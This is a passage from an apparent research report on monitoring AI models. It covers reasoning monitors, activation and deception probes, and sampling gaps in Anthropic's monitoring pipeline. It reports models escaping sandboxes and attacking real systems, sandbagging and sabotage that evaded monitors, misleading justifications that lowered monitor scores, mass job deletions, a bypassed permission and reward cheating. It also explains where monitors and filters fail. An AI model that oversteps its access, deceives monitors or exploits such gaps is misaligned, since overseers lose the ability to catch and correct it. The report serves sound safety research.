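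The researchers also followed two large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one run. It largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning.

An apparent decline in monitorability late in training, seen in a sandbagging test, turned out to be noise. If a change to the prompt has no effect on a model, random variation will still make it look influential about half the time, and the monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues corrected this in April 2026 by using 60% of the samples to check that an effect was real and the other 40% to score the monitor. With the correction, it became clear that too few real cases of sandbagging remained late in training to measure monitorability.

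OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning contains less information that would incriminate it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that the decline affected full monitors at most output lengths. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't fully compensate for the change between models.

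When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol, so lower monitorability didn't mean worse behaviour in these tests, though it does make good behaviour harder to verify.

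OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for capability alone to explain, and points to a change in architecture that lets the model do slightly more computation without writing. OpenAI considers the effect of that change minimal. If capability is the main cause, the problem will probably get worse with each generation unless developers find a way to counter it.

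### Follow-up questions

A monitor can sometimes get more evidence by questioning the model after it has answered. OpenAI kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the conversation and asked follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had meaningfully affected the model's choice. The monitor then read the reasoning the model wrote before replying to these questions.

Asking the models follow-up questions improved monitorability on average across four OpenAI models, especially when the original reasoning was short. Asking repeatedly improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. The researchers tried only a few questions and consider the results preliminary.

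The timing and wording of a question can change a model's answer. Anthropic paused the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing a malicious software package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. In another comparison, the model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when told that its answer was a private note.

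### Monitors replayed on the Anthropic incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises. One of these monitors runs offline and consists of a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter. It is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also to detect unusually reckless behaviour.

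This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. It flagged about 50% when the researchers showed it only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted.

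By contrast, the offline monitor caught the research model's incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. The monitor did not flag the messages, tool calls or tool results, perhaps because they did not make the harm clear.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor with reasoning | Probably missed it, with about 1% of actions flagged | Caught it, with about 50% of actions in the attack flagged | Caught it |
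| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
| Cyber classifiers | Caught it | Caught it | Caught it |

Auto mode checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. It mostly failed to block the research model's actions because they looked like a normal security exercise, and auto mode's instructions say not to block intended exercises.

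The cyber classifiers did well partly because they have a broader target, since they are meant to stop customers from using Claude for attacks. The instructions alone were enough to trigger them, because they described an offensive exercise. When the classifiers read only the actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. They would therefore also stop legitimate exercises. Anthropic does not use them or auto mode in security evaluations because both flag too much.

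Anthropic also built new blocking monitors to detect attempts to leave a sandbox, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. Because it built them after the first incidents came to light, this result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch failures nobody has seen yet.

The 50% figure for Mythos 5 has a similar limitation. It doesn't show how well the monitor separates real attacks from harmless security exercises, because we don't know how often it flags those exercises when it can't see the reasoning. The comparison does show that seeing the reasoning suppressed most of the flags, since the actions were the same with and without it.

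### Why more information made the monitor worse

An ideal reader can't lose by seeing more. It could always ignore the reasoning and apply the best possible rule to the actions alone. In the notation used earlier,

TV(actions and reasoning) ≥ TV(actions)

where TV is the total variation distance between harmless runs and failures. But this is a limit on the best detector, and a real monitor can weigh the evidence badly.

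Suppose a monitor reasonably estimates from an agent's actions alone that there is an 80% chance the agent is attacking a real system. The agent then writes that everything is simulated. If the monitor assumes that agents are 20 times as likely to write this in a simulation as on the real internet, its estimate falls to 17%. But if this agent would write it in either case, the statement is not evidence, and the estimate should stay at 80%.

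Mythos 5's statements seem to have been poor evidence. In the original run, the model's reasoning described 72% of the tool results as part of a simulation, although separate copies of the model judged most of the same results to be signs of a real system. Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan. Adding signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. A monitor that relied on what the model wrote about its environment could therefore have classified the same behaviour differently.

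*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found the same kind of error in a controlled comparison. A monitor judged whether a model's answer broke a set of written principles, first from the answer alone and then with the model's reasoning included. In some cases, it correctly identified a violation the first time but accepted the model's justification the second time. A larger monitor might resist such arguments, but running one on every transcript would be too expensive. Using a small monitor to choose which cases to escalate doesn't solve the problem, because it is unlikely to escalate a case once it has accepted the justification.

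### Adding a separate action-only monitor

These results favour running an action-only monitor alongside a full one. Suppose a full monitor catches 80 of 100 failures, and an action-only monitor catches 60, including 8 that the full monitor missed. Reviewing every run that either one flags would catch 88. If each monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate will be between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

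How a developer combines the two monitors' scores affects which runs get reviewed. If the action-only monitor gives a run 0.9 but the agent's excuse lowers the full monitor's score to 0.1, the average is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, averaging would leave the run unflagged, while a rule that accepts a flag from either monitor would send it for review. A large gap between the scores could itself be a reason to investigate. Guan and colleagues suggest studying how such monitors' errors differ and combining the monitors.

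An action-only monitor may need its own training and threshold. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* trained a small classifier on transcripts with reasoning, and the classifier's AUC was only 0.62 when the reasoning was missing. The developer may also want to leave the agent's final message out of the monitor's input, though many action-only monitors read it. Guan and colleagues found a few cases during training in which text in that message fooled their monitors.

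Some of an agent's claims can be checked without interpreting its behaviour. For example, network records can show whether traffic reached the public internet, regardless of what the model wrote. But a monitor that sees only actions would probably have missed the research model's incident, so it can't replace one that reads the reasoning.

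## Monitors that read a model's internal activations

A model's output can mislead a text monitor, as in the Mythos 5 incident. A probe reads the network's activations instead, but what it detects depends on the labelled examples it was trained on.

### How a linear probe works

For every token that a language model processes, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activation vector. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

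score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here the x values are the activations, the w values are the weights and b is the constant. If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, and b is −1, the sum is −0.5 and the score is 0.38. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers.

To find the weights, developers run the model on examples they have labelled as failures or harmless and record the activations. They then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find weights that push the scores towards 1 for failures and 0 for harmless examples. Finally, they set a threshold, often the score that only 1% of harmless examples exceed.

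A probe's designers choose which layer and token positions to read and how to combine the token scores. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared layers of Llama 3.3 70B on labelled data and chose layer 31 of 80. A probe can read just the last token, every token of an answer, or the model's reply to an added question such as "Did you lie?"

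### Combining token scores

Suppose a transcript has 10,000 tokens and the probe gives each ordinary token a score of 0.01. In a harmful transcript, 20 of the tokens score 1. The average score is then 0.010 for a harmless transcript and 0.012 for the harmful one. If the averages of harmless transcripts vary between 0.005 and 0.015, no threshold on the average can reliably separate harmful transcripts like this one from harmless ones.

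Taking the maximum gives the harmful transcript a score of 1, so the monitor catches it. But now a single mistake on any token is enough for a false alarm. If the false positive rate is 0.01% per token and errors on different tokens are independent, the share of harmless transcripts flagged is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The same probe would flag only 1% of harmless 100-token messages, so a threshold that works on short inputs can fail badly on long ones. To flag only 1% of the long transcripts, the probe would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million per token. In practice, false positives often cluster, so fewer transcripts are flagged. If they always came in runs of ten neighbouring tokens, the probe would flag about 10% of harmless long transcripts at its original rate.

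A compromise is to average the scores in a small moving window and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, one stray score of 1 raises the average only to about 0.11, while ten consecutive signal tokens raise it to 1. The method doesn't help if the 20 signal tokens are scattered across the transcript.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes user input. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short inputs. For tests on long inputs, they surrounded requests with code from software repositories, and the harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

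| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using maximum scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
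| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but its weighted average still diluted the signal over long inputs. Using the maximum score instead caught nearly every long attack but raised many more false alarms. One variant, trained with attention weights and then switched to maximum scores, had a 44% false positive rate on long inputs. The window rule avoided most of the missed attacks and most of the false alarms.

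Training on long inputs worked about as well as the window rule but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Input length doesn't explain all of the window probe's weaknesses. The probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and none of the monitors reliably detected deliberately disguised requests.

Running a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model monitor. The researchers also tried sending an input to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was uncertain. One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower overall error, although the margins of error overlapped. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyber misuse.

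The best combining rule depends on the target. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, and found that plain and weighted averages did best. This is probably because the whole conversation helps to show what is at stake. Their best probe detected 43% of these conversations at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor, which needed about a million times as much computation. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) looked for made-up facts in long answers, where a single sentence can contain the error. Maximum pooling had the highest average AUC in all six of its long-answer tests, but those answers were at most about 1,000 tokens long.

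### Apollo Research's deception probes

Experts can usually label a request for a cyberattack by reading it. A lie is harder to label because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model represents as true. In 2025, Apollo Research avoided this problem by training probes on pairs of examples that had identical answers and differed only in their instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

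The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one example, and a deceptive person in the other. Both examples continue with the same prewritten statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction came before the statement. The researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. They score a new answer by averaging the probe's scores for its tokens.

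The probes had AUCs above 0.96 on very different material, including sandbagging and a role-play in which a trading bot hides its insider trading from its boss. Apollo also reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent error in Apollo's published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of each answer's average score. With the threshold set correctly, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

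### Tests on other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues applied Apollo's method to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. The AUC ranged from 0.374, for lies told under pressure about known facts, to 0.984, for a game in which the model was instructed to lie. Probes trained on examples from the same set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained a usable signal that the original probe had not learned from Apollo's training pairs.

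A single improved probe raised the average AUC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each set raised it to 0.797, but this selection relied on the test results. In a fairer test that specified the kind of lie in advance, the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of 16 kinds.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also found large differences. It tested a linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1 at two depths, 20% and 66% of the way through the network. The last column gives the AUC of a separate probe that was trained on the same kind of lie and reads the deeper layer's response to a follow-up question.

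| Kind of lie | AUC at 20% depth | AUC at 66% depth | AUC when trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads the user about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the probe usually scored lies below honest answers. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of about 0.87, but a developer without labelled lies of that kind could not have known to reverse the scores.

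The better depth also varied with the kind of lie. By contrast, Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation among 2,000 probes, while the wording of the instructions explained 70.6%. They compared three layers that were closer together, which may be why the layer seemed to matter so little.

Most of these tests use models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, also tested lies that come from training. They built 13 model organisms from two recent Qwen models. One kind has learned that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

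The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For Apollo's probe, the median fell from 0.85 on lies the model was instructed to tell to 0.52 on lies it was trained to tell. The probe's AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of the drop in balanced accuracy probably came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. A new probe that read the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

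A language model that read the reasoning did much better, at 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured that monitor.

### What the probe has learned to detect

A probe can learn any feature that accompanied deception in its training data. In tests by Natarajan and colleagues, the general probe flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer to a question about the 737 MAX from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. The researchers suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

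They still argue that such probes detect an intention to deceive, because performance depended far more on the wording of the instructions than on the subject of the training facts. But a probe that detects instructions about dishonesty, whether or not the model follows them, would show the same pattern.

In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested two of Apollo's probes on honest text that shared surface features with deception, such as sarcasm, and the probes raised false alarms. Apollo had acknowledged that its probes might respond to the topic of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that probes trained on narrow data seem to rely on style, such as hedging and shorter answers. More varied training data reduced this reliance.

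A more general signal of deception may exist. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. A probe that used only 8 to 15 components of the activations did nearly as well as one trained on the test material. But the search for those components used labels from the test material, which a developer facing a new kind of deception would not have.

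Even a perfect deception probe would miss a harmful model that isn't deceiving anyone. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that hides its aim with one that learned to believe in it. One probe detected the first model in 100% of cases and the second in none.

### The shortage of reliable labels

Better training data requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that too few exist. For example, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is hard to label, because it may be responding by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

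Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. In one honesty test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. The model assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. Instructions can also change what a model treats as true. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers had great difficulty getting Gemini to say otherwise. They suggest that its answers about its identity may have been sincere.

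Researchers can label a case as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Tests on these cases can't show whether a probe also detects deception that the model doesn't write down, where a probe would be most useful. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

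Wrong labels can make a good probe look bad, or give a high score to a probe that has learned the same mistake as the labeller. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check a published set of answers to hazardous questions, and its judgments differed from 34% of the labels that marked answers as lies.

### Evidence that the text does not contain

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) works around the shortage by training probes on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. A reader can label these statements without making claims about the model's hidden beliefs. The researchers, most of them at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, collected 163,016 transcripts and tested whether the probes could also detect lies that can't be identified from the transcript.

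In the clearest test, two model organisms denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts were structurally identical, so a text monitor would have no basis for telling them apart. A probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate.

Two networks can also differ in ways unrelated to lying, so comparisons within a single model are important. For eight model organisms, the researchers compared false denials of the model's own goal with honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUC was at least 0.904 for five of the eight. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues, whose probes were trained on much less varied data and read a single layer.

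This evidence may be available without a probe. A simpler score comes from asking each model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it assigns to admitting and denying a lie. This score had a median AUC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908.

The probes also worked on agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave large current models ordinary tasks and, in some runs, also told them to carry out a hidden task. After each action, the researchers added a question about whether the model had done anything the user hadn't asked for. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The gap was larger at a 1% false positive rate. For Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open model.

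The text monitors read only the agent's actions and tool results, and they would probably have done better if they had also read its reasoning. The agent was instructed to commit the sabotage, so these results may not carry over to a model that commits sabotage without being told to.

Activations provide evidence beyond the transcript only if they come from the model that wrote it. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations, so the probes could use only what the transcripts contained. On falsified statements, a probe had an AUC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate and just 18.9% at 1%.

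A probe can miss a model's hidden goal if the model behaves differently with different users. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. When asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free user. If so, the denial might not count as a lie, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would still miss the goal.

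## Monitoring only part of a model's activity

A probe or text monitor can catch a failure only if somebody runs it on the activity where the failure happens. Reading everything with a large model is expensive, so developers monitor some kinds of activity in full, sample others and leave some out. Anthropic has published enough detail about its monitoring system to estimate how partial monitoring affects the chance of detection.

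### Anthropic's monitoring pipeline in April 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* describes an offline system that monitors the work Claude models do for most of the company's employees. Two monitors, both Claude Opus 4.6 with special instructions, read this work first. One sees only the completion, which is what the model writes in a single step, including its reasoning. The other also sees the prompt, which for an agent normally contains the record of the run so far.

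| Activity | Completion-only monitor reads | Prompt-and-completion monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the most common agent software | All steps with written reasoning | 25% of steps that take an action |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of steps with written reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No further sample | A further 0.02% |
| Steps that the completion-only monitor flags | Already read | All |

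The last row partly makes up for the low sampling rates. Suppose the completion-only monitor flags 72% of harmful steps, which was its recall on one of Anthropic's test sets. In the most common agent software, the second monitor would receive those 72% and a sampled quarter of the remaining 28%, or 79% in total. But a step that looks harmless without its prompt has only a 25% chance of reaching the second monitor.

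A second stage removes common kinds of false alarm, discarding 95% of the flags from the prompt-and-completion monitor. A summarising tool then picks out the most worrying of the rest. At the earlier figure of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, this leaves 5,000, from which the tool must select the 50 or so that researchers read.

### The chance of sampling a harmful step

Suppose a monitor reads each step with probability r, and a run contains k harmful steps. The chance that it misses all of them is (1 − r)ᵏ, so

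P(at least one harmful step sampled) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

| Sampling rate | 1 harmful step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Steps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% | 11 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | About 15,000 |

The same ten-step failure is therefore very likely to reach the monitor in one piece of software and very unlikely to reach it in another, a difference that an average would not show. If 90% of such failures happened where the rate is 25% and the rest where it is 0.2%, the monitor would receive at least one step from 85% of failures overall but miss nearly all of those that happened at the 0.2% rate.

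The formula assumes that the software samples each step independently. If it sampled whole runs instead, a 25% rate would give a 25% chance of reading a harmful run, however many harmful steps the run contained. Anthropic says its 25% sample covers most prompts from the common agent software because most transcripts contain many actions, which suggests that it samples steps.

Each prompt normally includes the agent's earlier steps, so a later sample can include a harmful action that wasn't sampled directly. If an agent takes one harmful action and then nine more actions, a 25% sample again has a 94% chance of including a text that shows the harmful one. If the harmful action comes last, only one text shows it, and the chance falls to 25%.

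Sampling a harmful step isn't enough if the monitor doesn't recognise it. If the monitor recognises a share d of the harmful steps it reads, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, the chance of a flag is

1 − (1 − rd)ᵏ

With ten steps, a 25% sampling rate and 30% recognition, the chance of detecting at least one step is 54%, compared with 94% if the monitor recognised every failure it sampled. In practice, a monitor that misreads one step will often misread the next for the same reason. If it never recognises a particular kind of failure, more steps don't increase the chance of detection.

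### Recall on different test sets

Anthropic tested the prompt-and-completion monitor on several collections of known failures. An early version gave its verdict directly, while a later one wrote out its reasoning first. The table shows the share of cases each version flagged. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can complete a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Minimal-LinuxBench is an unpublished test of the same kind, which Anthropic considers closer to how it uses agents itself.

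| Test set | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that people made in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour or scheming | 92% | 100% |
| A larger set including the three above, with 200,000 tokens of harmless text added before | 81% | 87% |
| The same set with 400,000 harmless tokens added before | 77% | 87% |
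| SHADE-Arena, when the agent reasoned in writing | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, when the agent completed the hidden task | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, a set of 20 difficult transcripts | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard with 200,000 harmless tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| MonitorBench Hard with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic, where fewer flags are better | 0.3% | 1% |

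Apart from the tests with added text, the later version did worst on the internal transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risks. It caught five of the seven, but with so few transcripts its true recall could be anywhere from 29% to 96%. The two versions differed by only one transcript on this set, so the result doesn't show that either is better.

Adding harmless text affected the sets very differently. On MonitorBench Hard, the later version's recall fell from 87% to 63% when the text came before the failure, and to 32% when it also came after. On the larger internal set, doubling the text from 200,000 to 400,000 tokens made no difference to the later version. The failures in the internal set may have been more blatant, but Anthropic does not explain the difference.

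Anthropic considers the test with text on both sides of the failure less like its real system, where the monitor reads the same transcript many times as it grows, so at least one reading may come soon after the failure. This argument is good when the sampling rate is high. At 25%, the monitor reads on average one of the four steps that start with the harmful one. At 0.2%, the average wait is 500 steps, and a lot of harmless text may have followed the failure by then. A low sampling rate can therefore also make the monitor less likely to recognise the failure when it reads the transcript.

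The completion-only monitor caught 96% of the SHADE-Arena conversations that Anthropic had selected for stealthiness, and at least one step from each of three model organisms. It caught only 72% of a set of artificial single completions. In some of the cases it missed, the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic would still like the monitor to flag the clearest of these, but a developer interested only in harmful actions might not count them as misses.

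A monitor's measured miss rate can vary widely depending on how its test cases are made. In Anthropic's results, it ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

### Flags that never reached a reviewer

Anthropic tested the second stage by adding the five transcripts from its internal exercise to a day's traffic, and it forwarded four of them. That is encouraging for a filter that removes 95% of flags, but with only five cases, the true forwarding rate could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Anthropic did not similarly test flags from the completion-only monitor. It also regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall, so the result may not apply to the version in use a month later.

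In real use, the pipeline missed two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both, but the second stage did not pass either on to the researchers. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of failure, such as an attempt to sabotage safety research. The deletions clearly went against what users wanted, and Anthropic would like the pipeline to report such cases.

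If the second stage passed on each true flag independently with 80% probability, it would lose the flags for both deletions only 4% of the time. The two losses were probably not independent, because the same emphasis in the filter could have caused both. If it did, the filter would probably also remove the flag for a third deletion. Making the first-stage monitor more sensitive would not have helped, because it had already flagged both deletions.

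Mass deletions are also easy to notice without a monitor, so Anthropic could identify them as misses. It might never have learned of a subtle bug that the second stage discarded. The overall pipeline did find several of the most serious actions during Mythos Preview's deployment, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

People can also discard correct flags. Anthropic separately checks its training tasks for faults, such as ways to earn a reward by cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026, these checks were flagging problems faster than people could deal with them.

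Multiplying the chance that a failure is sampled by the recall of each stage gives a rough estimate of the pipeline's overall recall. For a failure with ten harmful steps in the common agent software, the chance of sampling is 94% and the two stages have recall of 87% and 80%, which gives about 66%. For traffic sampled at 0.2%, the same calculation gives 1.4%. Both results are only rough estimates for the real system, because the figures come from different test sets and the calculation treats the stages as independent. The 66% figure could also be too low, because it leaves out failures that the completion-only monitor would send for a full reading. A researcher also still has to recognise the failure in the summary.

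The same losses affect estimates of how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic estimates from the offline pipeline that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its reckless actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (two in a million). If the pipeline detected half of these cases, the true rate would be twice the estimate.

### How Anthropic found the 2026 incidents

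Anthropic discovered the four cybersecurity incidents described earlier by searching old transcripts. It began the search because OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a sandbox. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, found three incidents, and disclosed them on 30 July.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why that search was incomplete. The company had used an AI agent to finish it quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. They contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

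The Office of US Rep. Casar had identified the same weakness. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, it asked which dates, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. A search can rule out further incidents only in the transcripts it includes.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations outside cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents, which are models that carry out parts of another model's task. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

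A random sample of 0.2% of the 481 million transcripts, nearly a million in all, would have had only a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven runs that made up the four incidents. The search could cover every transcript because its first stage looked for something simple.

Finding all four again is only weak evidence of how many incidents the search would miss. A search that detects 47% of incidents would find four out of four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four before it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than an unknown case. A search for signs of internet access is also badly suited to finding failures inside Anthropic's own systems, such as the deleted cluster jobs.

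### Activity outside coverage

The April pipeline did not cover training or most evaluations. Anthropic kept transcripts of all its training runs and most evaluations, so it could search them later, but storing transcripts does not alert anyone to a problem. In August, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it used automated review on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

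Anthropic argued in April that gaps in monitoring coverage probably have a similar effect to reducing recall by a fixed amount. When asked to guess the monitoring system's main weaknesses, Mythos Preview did not mention them, so the company thought the model was unlikely to exploit them deliberately.

But failures can concentrate in unmonitored activity even if no model is trying to avoid monitoring. All four known incidents of this severity happened in cybersecurity evaluations from one outside partner, which made up a small share of all activity. Anthropic points out that such evaluations are unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and developers run them thousands of times.

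In a test on realistic examples of cheating, a key component of Anthropic's training monitors detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as a severe problem. One of the misses was an attempt to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor classified as inefficient rather than as cheating. A monitor can reveal a common habit even if it misses many examples, so detecting a pattern of cheating is easier than detecting every case. Anthropic acknowledges that the training monitors might not reliably catch rare incidents, even ones as serious as those from Mythos Preview's early use.

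Another gap lasted eleven months. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with automatic filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' exchanges until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

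The 133 million exchanges amount to roughly 400,000 a day. If one in a million had contained something the filters should have blocked, there would have been 133 such cases. The filters' recall on these exchanges was zero, however well they performed elsewhere. Results from customers' conversations can't be used to estimate what the filters missed, because contractors may use the models differently.

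After the July incidents, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other uses of agents inside the company. As of the August report, monitoring still excluded some employees and some activity on sensitive computing clusters. In one case in that report, a model had bypassed a permission, and Anthropic could not confirm part of its account because there was no monitoring record.

Anthropic can find some of Claude's failures without a monitor. Employees review Claude's code and research results, security systems watch for unusual network activity, and customers report strange behaviour by email or on social media. Anthropic considers these checks important because its staff know that the model often makes mistakes. However, the checks are better at catching failures with visible effects, and someone may dismiss a deliberate error as an ordinary one.

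### Would repeated misbehaviour be caught?

Anthropic argues that a model willing to attack once would probably attack again, giving its offline monitoring more chances to catch the model. It doesn't claim that the monitoring would catch every harmful act. An attack here means an attempt at one of six kinds of dangerous action, such as putting a backdoor in code or copying the model's own weights to an outside server.

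Suppose a model has n good opportunities and independently attacks at each with probability p. The value of p most likely to produce exactly one attack is 1/n, which gives

P(exactly one attack) = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

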